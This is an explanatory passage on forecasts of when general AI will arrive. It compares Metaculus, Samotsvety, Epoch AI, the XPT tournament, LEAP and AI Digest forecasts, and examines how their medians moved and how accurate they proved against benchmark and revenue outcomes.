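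| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, when fitted with suitable robotic parts |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges do their best to expose the machine. Both questions exclude systems that bundle separate programs, each built for one task.

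A question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it qualifies. Under the rules of the easier question, reproduced in Our World in Data (2023), the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle any dispute by majority vote. The official date is the day the system first became public, so a question may resolve to a date already past. One Manifold market copies the criteria for general AI but lets a similar committee resolve the market without waiting for a dispute, so the same system could settle one question before the other.

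Neither Metaculus question had resolved as of the latest 2026 forecasts. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports an informal tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which only the Atari game remained unmet on the easier question's list. Others could count differently, since companies rarely publish enough about their training data to show that a model saw fewer than ten SAT exams. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four conditions because it was the only adversarial one. Developers have little commercial reason to train a leading model on a game from 1984, so the easier question may stay open partly because nobody has tried to meet its last remaining condition.

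On the harder list, leading models have passed the 90% average on MMLU, but robotics lags behind. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice organisation, argues that the robotics condition could delay the answer until long after AI can do most office work. It also argues that a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because nothing on the list tests long projects or new scientific ideas. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* had a price of 76%, though with only seven traders.

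### How the medians moved

The October 2022 medians in the table below come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The spring 2022 and spring 2023 medians come from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the 2020 figure comes from 80,000 Hours. The later figures come from Metaculus itself.

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | — | About 50 years away |
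| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | — | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | — |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Much of the fall in the medians came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Between spring and October 2022, the median for weakly general AI moved about 14 years earlier and the median for general AI about 17. In those months Google announced PaLM, a very large language model, and DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Gato was weak at many of these tasks, but it resembled the unified system that the questions describe. The medians moved less around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, by about two years for weakly general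 AI and eight or nine for general AI.

The timing of a change in the forecast is only circumstantial evidence of what caused it. Metaculus lets users vote on which factors matter, but in October 2025 the list under Anthony's question did little to explain the changes. A war over Taiwan had 27 votes, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22. The later changes are even harder to attribute to particular releases. The median arrival date for general AI shifted later by three years during 2025, then earlier by about two and a half.

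The crowd also grew, from 314 forecasters on the general AI question in October 2022 to about 1,900 four years later. Under the recency weights that Metaculus has used, the newest 60 or so of 1,800 forecasts carry half the total weight. If those 60 people agreed on a date, the other 1,740 could not move the median away from it. The median can therefore shift because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind.

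### Seven dates for five different events

Before comparing these dates with other groups' forecasts, it helps to see what each group was forecasting.

| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | One system meets the four easier conditions | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | One system meets the four harder conditions, including robotics | November 2030 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes an adversarial Turing test against a very knowledgeable person who can consult experts | 2041 |
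| XPT AI experts, 2022 | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers expert questions, solves programming problems and learns *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
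| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

80,000 Hours labels the Metaculus, XPT and Samotsvety forecasts as using the same definition, but only Metaculus required a robot.

Eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave, on average, a 31% chance of general AI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. In the group's previous exercise, members gave only a 32% chance by late 2042. Since then, they had tried the latest systems, thought more about how AI might progress year by year, and come to rely less on formulas such as Laplace's rule of succession. They thought the chance by 2030 would be about 20% higher if there were no conflict over Taiwan.

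The date of 2041 is the mean of the eight members' medians, which ranged from 2034 to 2060. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports it "with a standard deviation of 9 years", which measures how much the members' medians differed. Each member was far less certain than the range of about 2032 to 2050 that this figure might suggest. On average, they put the year by which general AI had a 10% chance of arriving at 2026, and the year for a 90% chance at 2164. The second average leaves out two members who thought the chance might never reach 90% because another catastrophe could come first.

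The XPT's question about "advanced AI" combined conditions from the two Metaculus questions. Its conditions were harder to meet than those for weakly general AI and, apart from the Atari game, easier than those for general AI. If Metaculus users had answered it in October 2022, their date would probably have fallen between their medians for those two questions, 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' date of 2060 was at least 20 years later, so differences in definition do not explain most of the gap between the two groups. Months of discussion cut the spread of the superforecasters' dates by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%.

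The XPT also asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that general AI existed:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The 9% is the median of only five people's answers. Using one person as judge avoids a long list of tests, but forecasters have to predict his standards as well as the technology. He would be 127 in 2100, so the last column makes sense only as a forecast of what someone like him would conclude.

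Superforecasters gave much later dates in the survey after the tournament. They put only a 13% chance on general AI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound economic change. Some of their answers were inconsistent even when the definition stayed the same. Their median probability of economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 was 3.8%, but their median for the same event before 2100 was 3%, even though the second period includes the first.

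The LEAP forecasts are newer, but their dates are conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50/80). The Forecasting Research Institute gives conditional dates of 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, which puts 62.5% at roughly 2057, about 27 years after Metaculus's date for general AI. Part of this gap may reflect different definitions rather than real disagreement, because LEAP's definition covers every desk job, whereas a system could meet Metaculus's conditions and still fail at many of them.

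Prediction markets on general AI have the same problem with definitions. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in March 2025. One trader was betting against it because of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system. Another refused to bet because "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased, would judge the outcome. Because the price reflects such concerns, it is hard to convert into a date for general AI.

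### Combining forecasts that already borrow from one another

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to combine the main forecasts of general or "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Eight staff members rated how far they trusted each source, and Epoch used the average ratings as weights. These are the forecasts that rested on people's judgement:

| Source | Median | Weight |
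|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 40% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 2039 | 23% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2040 | 17% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2060 | 12% |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 2059 | 8% |
| **Combined** | **2045** | |

Epoch separately combined five mathematical models and got a median arrival year of 2089. It gave half the weight to Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, and when someone could afford it. That model's median was 2052. Another model, with 28% of the weight, treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and gives a 20% chance of success by 2100.

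Epoch took an ordinary weighted mean of the models, which make competing assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for the judgements, each of which combines many kinds of evidence.

The models' combined forecast depends heavily on how much the staff trusted each model. With ordinary averages, one staff member's weights would give a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while another's would give 41%. The judgements were already similar to one another, so their combined forecasts under the eight sets of weights range only from 54% to 59%.

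The review changed Samotsvety's figures. David Atkinson, who worked on it, fitted a smooth curve to each member's answers before combining them. This gave a 28% chance of general AI by 2030 and a median of 2043, the figures later reviews often quote. It also put the 10% point at 2024, although none of the eight members had put it before 2025, and gave an 89% chance by 2100, higher than six of them had said. The type of curve Epoch used always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent a member who thinks general AI may never arrive.

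Agreement among the judgements is weaker evidence because the forecasters did not work separately. Samotsvety based its definition on a Metaculus question. Cotra's personal forecast came from her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review. Some XPT teams cited Cotra and Karnofsky, and noted that other forecasts had recently shifted to earlier dates. A combined forecast can therefore include the same influential argument several times.

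A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about one and a half. Nobody knows the true correlation for these forecasts, but it is unlikely to be near zero. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and consider the shift towards earlier dates in all of them a stronger signal for that reason. But the people behind all three saw the same AI releases, and many had read the same reports.

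A forecaster who borrows from Cotra's model can still add information by finding a mistake in it and correcting for it. But a combined median doesn't show which forecasters did this and which only copied the model's date.

Dashboards make the process faster but have the same weakness. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* describes a website that merges forecasts from several platforms into one "inconsistent" timeline. Forecasts from a single platform can also fit together badly. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months later. That puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median date for general AI. An ordinary reader would expect general AI to come first, although medians do not have to add up exactly and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question.

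### Did the crowd update too slowly?

Forecasters should not expect their own probabilities to rise or fall on average, so if a crowd's probabilities keep rising predictably, the crowd is reacting too slowly.

This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not to a median date. Suppose general AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. In January 2020 its median date would be mid-2033. If it had not arrived by January 2026, the median would be mid-2039, even if nobody had learned anything else about AI. A median should therefore move later in uneventful years. The median for weakly general AI moved later by about 21 months in the roughly 30 months between spring 2023 and October 2025, which does not imply that forecasters had become more pessimistic about progress.

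The early record looks like slow updating, but a rational crowd could also have produced it. The general AI median moved earlier at each of the next four points in the table after 2020, and by more than 25 years in a single year. If moves in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight. A rational crowd can also make a huge revision when the news is surprising enough. Evidence that people could have predicted the revision would count against the crowd being rational.

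Both medians were later in October 2025 than in spring 2023, so the earlier fall did not continue. The crowd's 2023 forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI also proved too early by the question's own rules, since that date passed with the question still open. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the forecasters gave only a 50% chance by that date and the question may have stayed open because of its Atari game requirement.

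Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly everyone except AI company leaders underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. He says he underestimated it too. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one, but AI stayed on the faster trend.

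A forecast can be too low even when the forecaster updates quickly. If the two trends seemed equally likely in early 2025, a forecast halfway between them was reasonable, and Todd was unlucky. He would have been updating slowly if he had stayed near the halfway point as evidence for the faster trend accumulated, but he says he had corrected his forecasts by the end of 2025. Many of the errors he cites also came from the same acceleration, so they are not independent.

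LEAP's comparison is cleaner because the same people answered twice. Its panel forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. A single rise could be a sensible response to nine months of news, but further rises in the superforecasters' forecasts in later surveys would strengthen the case that they update too slowly.

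A better test would use Metaculus's long series to check whether changes in the probability of general AI by a fixed year predict later changes in the same direction. The test would have to hold the group of forecasters constant, since new arrivals can move the aggregate without anyone changing their mind. It would also have to allow for forecasters visiting the site at different times, which can move the aggregate gradually even if each person updates fully when they visit.

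## The 2022 tournament's AI forecasts scored in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and FRI published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants faced 59 questions, and FRI apparently reaches 172 by counting forecasts for different years separately. The resolved questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

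The study compares superforecasters, domain experts, the public and simple trend rules on the same questions. Such comparisons were rare. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reviewed earlier research for them, but one contributor thought Tetlock's study of political experts did not qualify, because nobody had yet identified a group of skilled amateurs to compare the experts with.

### Putting different questions on one scale

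FRI reported accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person. It did so because averaging an error of $3 on the price of hydrogen with an error of 10 points on a mathematics test would be meaningless.

The usual method is to subtract the typical error on a question from a person's error and divide by the standard deviation of everyone's errors. Suppose the typical forecaster misses the price of hydrogen by $3.50, with a standard deviation of $1. Someone who misses by $3 is then half a standard deviation better than typical. Someone who misses the mathematics score by 10 points is also half a standard deviation better if the typical error is 15 and the standard deviation is 10. Organisers can average these standardised scores even when people answered different questions, as in the XPT.

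FRI compared the participants with a separate sample of educated members of the public. These people had not signed up for a four-month tournament or discussed the questions in teams, so a gap between the two groups could reflect effort and interest as well as forecasting skill.

### Results on the AI questions

AI advanced faster than both groups expected on MATH, on MMLU, on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had put on these outcomes:

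| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | **2.5** |

In the first three rows, a probability for "the outcome" has to refer to a range of scores, because any exact score, such as 94.8%, has almost no chance of being the result. The choice of range can change the probability a lot. Suppose a forecaster's 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for a benchmark are 80%, 88% and 95%, and the result is 94.8%. The forecaster gave a 20% chance to the range between the 75th and 95th percentiles, which contains the result, but only a little over 5% to a score of 94.8% or more.

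A low percentage also doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was bad. If someone divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have put only 10% on the range that contains the result. Comparing the groups is more informative than looking at either group's figure alone, because both figures refer to the same outcome. In every row, the experts had given that outcome more than twice as much probability as the other group had.

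The Olympiad figures are easier to interpret because they are probabilities of gold by the end of 2025. The experts' 8.6% was close to the 8% that Christiano had given in his bet with Yudkowsky, and the superforecasters' 2.3% was much lower. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' figure has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' has 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

Both groups also expected slow growth in spending on AI. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of the cost of the largest training run with the assumptions in a model by Epoch AI:

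| | Current cost | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million | 6.4% to 11% |
| Experts | $60 million | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Epoch AI | $60 million | 34% to 91.4% |

The cost after eight years would be about $81 million at the XPT superforecasters' fastest growth rate and $250 million at the XPT experts' fastest rate, compared with about $620 million at Epoch's slowest rate. Epoch's figures are also estimates, so this comparison can't establish how accurate the forecasts were. But it suggests that the low benchmark forecasts were part of a wider expectation that AI would develop gradually. Some teams argued that training costs had been stable for years and that companies were cutting costs.

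### How much four AI results can show

The ratios in the first table measure how strongly each result favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

An observer who had trusted both groups equally would then think the experts' view of AI progress 65 times as credible as the superforecasters'.

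The results were not independent, though, because all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. Suppose each group believed that AI progress would be either fast or slow, and that fast progress would produce all four results. If the superforecasters gave fast progress a 10% chance and the experts gave it 25%, the four results would favour the experts by a factor of only 2.5. The real factor probably lies between 2.5 and 65.

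Including the Olympiad result also favoured the experts, because the XPT asked for the year of AI's first gold and, like Metaculus's open-ended date questions, this could resolve by 2025 only if the event came early. Without the Olympiad, the experts are still ahead, with an average probability of 30% against 12.2% for the superforecasters, but the product of the ratios falls from 65 to about 17.

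Another weakness is the small number of AI specialists. So few of them forecast training costs that the comparison with Epoch had to combine them with other experts. A few well-informed people could have produced much of the experts' advantage.

The study's results match Steinhardt's provisional ranking from 2023, but this is only partly new evidence, because he judged the same people's forecasts on two of the same benchmarks.

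### Level across all subjects

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The percentiles in this table assume that scores follow a bell curve:

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | Equivalent percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least accurate XPT groups | 0.18 | 57th and 50th |
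| Median XPT participant and the public | 1.82 | 50th and 3rd |
| Median of participants' forecasts and an individual | About 1 | 84th and 50th |

The difference in accuracy between the XPT's superforecasters and experts was not statistically significant. The gap between these groups and the public was ten times as large. Accuracy therefore varied much more with participation in the tournament than with whether a participant was a superforecaster or an expert.

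Taking the median of the forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it could not correct errors that most forecasters shared, such as the experts' low forecasts for the MATH benchmark.

Individual forecasters did not beat either "no change" or an extension of the current trend. FRI found weak evidence that the median forecast was more accurate than "no change", but the median did not beat the trend. This does not mean that the trend was clearly better, because a small advantage for either would be hard to detect with 38 questions, many of them related.

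### Why the simple rules did so well

FRI's explanation is that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules forecast both well.

If 20 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, there is a 54% chance that none will. If none does, a rule that gives every event 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecaster who correctly says 3% gets 0.0009. Over many sets of such events, the forecaster would do better, averaging 0.0291 against the rule's 0.03. But a tournament covers only one set, so the rule is more likely than not to win it.

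Standardising scores can make tiny differences look important. If almost everyone gives an unlikely event a 1% to 5% chance and it doesn't happen, their scores will be very close together. Someone who said 10% may then be several standard deviations worse than typical, even though their Brier score is only 0.01. That can count against them as much as a large error in forecasting an AI benchmark.

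The rules therefore did well partly because of which questions FRI asked and because the period was quiet. If one of the unlikely events had happened, "no change" would have scored much worse. A rule that never predicts a nuclear attack is useless to someone who wants warning of one, however well it scores in years without an attack.

An average over 38 questions also does not show how well the rules would do on AI questions alone. MATH is a useful example because Minerva's jump to 50.3% came on 30 June 2022, just as the tournament was starting. Metaculus's question resolved at 94.8%. Measured against that figure, a forecast of no change from Minerva's record would have been about 44 points too low for the end of 2024, and the experts' median of 80% was about 15 points too low. A straight line at the pace Steinhardt had calculated that July would have passed 100% by the end of 2023, but if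 capped at 100%, it would have been only about 5 points too high.

Extrapolating the trend on MATH gave a more accurate forecast than the experts did, at least when the trend was calculated after the jump. A week earlier, the same method would have produced a much flatter line and a poor forecast. Trend extrapolation still requires judgment about which data to use and how to treat a sudden jump.

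### Too much optimism about climate technology

Underestimating AI could have been part of a general pessimism about new technology. The climate questions count against this, because both groups expected more progress than happened:

| | Superforecasters' median for 2024 | Domain experts' median for 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
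| CO₂ captured directly from the air, tonnes per year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Someone using either rule would have done well without knowing any chemistry, because the technology stayed at such a small scale.

The superforecasters were closer on both climate questions, and the experts were closer on all four AI results. In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was unusually fast, and less accurate on climate, where progress was disappointing. The experts may just have been optimistic about their own subjects, without any special insight into which technologies would succeed, but two fields are too few to tell.

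Open Philanthropy (2023) had reported similarly mixed errors on Metaculus, where users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power. Raising every technology forecast would have made the hydrogen and computing forecasts worse. Even within AI, a correction based on benchmarks might not suit forecasts of economic effects.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

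A Vox column described the XPT as one of the most promising ways to judge between experts who disagree about AI. The hope was that the forecasters with the best short-term records would agree on the long-term risks.

FRI tested this by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

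In the XPT, superforecasters were no more accurate than experts on short-range questions, and the more accurate participants did not give lower estimates of AI risk. This weakens an argument for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates, which relies on their reputation for short-range accuracy. The argument for the experts has a similar problem. They predicted AI benchmark results better, but someone can do that and still be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

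With equal weights, the average of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is 1.7%. If the AI results did count as evidence about risk, and the experts therefore got 2.5 times as much weight, the average would rise to 2.3%. With 65 times as much weight, it would rise to almost 3%. The four AI results could therefore raise the combined estimate by less than a factor of two, even on the reading most favorable to the experts. Ignoring the experts altogether would cut it by more than a factor of four, and the accuracy study gives no justification for doing that.

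The lack of a correlation is weak evidence. Participants agreed significantly more about near-term AI developments than about AI risk, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and when people give similar forecasts, luck explains more of the difference in their scores.

Luck also hides real correlations. If *r* is the true correlation between forecasting skill and belief about risk, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

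*r* × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill).

If only a quarter of the variation comes from skill, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation of 0.15 would be barely statistically significant, and researchers would miss it about half the time. Nobody knows the true share for the XPT, but it may well be low because each person answered only some of the questions.

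Most of the 38 questions were also not about AI. Skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judgement about AI. A test using only AI questions would therefore be more relevant, but it would have even fewer results.

Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find out which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight in longer-range forecasts. More questions would reduce the role of luck, but researchers would still need to check whether accuracy over two years predicts accuracy over ten or fifty. FRI's first attempt to check found no sign of a link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about risk.

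The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Some concern AI's effects on society, including labor force participation in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These are closer to what the two sides disagreed about than benchmark scores are. FRI plans to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead view existential risk differently from those who do not.

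## Forecasts made since late 2024 and what happened

The XPT's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. People forecasting AI since late 2024 have had far more benchmark results to extrapolate from, and by December 2026 many of their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, ran an online survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Most had found it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X.

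Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior and worried about AI. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years of experience or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

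These were their forecasts for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
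| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so two benchmarks have a second starting score. Even using the later scores for those two, the median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks. The advantage was small on SWE-bench, where the median missed by 7 points and "no change" by 9. On FrontierMath, the median missed by less than a point and "no change" by almost 17.

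The survey's closing date strongly affected the FrontierMath forecast. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's score of 24% already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the model's announcement, so their forecast was too low within weeks. If the survey had closed in mid-December, FrontierMath would have looked like another case of forecasters badly underestimating AI.

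On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a model starts with, and 1 matches the level human experts reached. The highest possible average is about 1.82, but some respondents forecast more than that, apparently without checking the limit. The result of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Newer models might have scored higher, so the median forecast could have been too low.

Respondents' written reasons help explain the 20-point miss on Cybench. Some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench, respondents expected companies to train their models for the test and scores to keep climbing quickly towards the ceiling. In Epoch's own tests, models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

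### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The survey's largest error was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate of sales.

An outdated starting figure explains some of this. The survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

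But respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share rose from roughly 0.4% to 0.6%.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give much help with these weapons to people with only basic training. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, though three ratings by one company are little evidence of forecasting skill.

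People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are little help in predicting when AI will replace human workers.

### Intervals that are too narrow

A median forecast can be accurate even if individual forecasters misjudge their own uncertainty. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. He asked for 90% confidence intervals on quantities. In a follow-up, Carlini (2025) found signs of overconfidence in the intervals, although it was too early to grade the answers.

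A group's 90% intervals can be too narrow whatever the answer turns out to be. If 40% of readers give ranges entirely below some value and another 40% give ranges entirely above it, at least 40% of the ranges must miss, when only 10% should. This shows that the group is overconfident, but not which people are wrong.

### How LEAP chose and paid its panel

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers who happened to see its survey. For LEAP, FRI instead drew up lists of people policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which began in June 2025. The 339 experts who completed at least one survey included 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

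Panellists answer five or six questions roughly once a month, and FRI plans to continue the surveys for at least three years. FRI gives panellists past data and the exact resolution rules. They explain their reasoning in writing and, for quantities, usually state a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000 and members of the public $8 per survey, with prizes for accuracy and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

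Critics of the XPT had objected that many of its experts had ties to effective altruism, and FRI tried to avoid this in LEAP. But 28% of the experts who answered LEAP's first survey had such ties, compared with 14% of those on FRI's original lists. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the lists. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to match the lists, the main results hardly changed. However, changing the weight given to economists, for example, would not remove the bias if those who agreed to take part were more interested in AI than those who refused.

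### What the panel expected

The experts generally expected faster progress than the public did. Their median forecast for FrontierMath by the end of 2030 was 75%, compared with the public's 50%. They expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by then, while the public expected 10%.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though their forecasts were slightly lower overall. The gap had been much larger in the XPT, where experts gave more than twice as much probability as superforecasters to the benchmark results that occurred. On some questions, superforecasters gave higher forecasts than experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. A later survey, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*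 (2026), asked when AI would overtake superforecasters.

The four kinds of expert gave similar medians, but individuals disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues measured this by combining the experts' probability curves into one and splitting its variance:

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' means.

If two experts expect 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance from their own uncertainty and the variance from their disagreement are both 100, so the two contribute equally. The split was similar among LEAP's experts, with 49% of the variation coming from their own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. Their median forecast for AI-assisted work was 18%, but a quarter of experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more.

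### LEAP's forecasts so far

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, scored the panel's forecasts and his own. The table combines his figures with FRI's. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
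| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

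The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, more than most of the LEAP panel did. AI Digest's median respondent had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, at least half a year before LEAP asked its panel. On this benchmark, a self-selected group of AI enthusiasts did better than most members of a carefully chosen panel that had more recent information. LEAP's sampling makes it a better guide to what experts believe, but doesn't make those beliefs more accurate.

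Todd attributes part of his error to how he read the scores. If progress follows a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Log odds are a convenient scale for this, because they treat low scores in nearly the same way and cannot produce a forecast above 100%. Suppose someone at the end of 2025 wanted to extend FrontierMath's trend for another year on that scale:

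| Starting point of the trend | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 24%, after o3's announcement | 60% |
| 2%, a few weeks earlier | 95% |

The second forecast looks very accurate compared with the actual 94%, but it depends on treating the jump from o3 as part of the normal trend. The same kind of assumption had failed on MATH after Minerva's jump.

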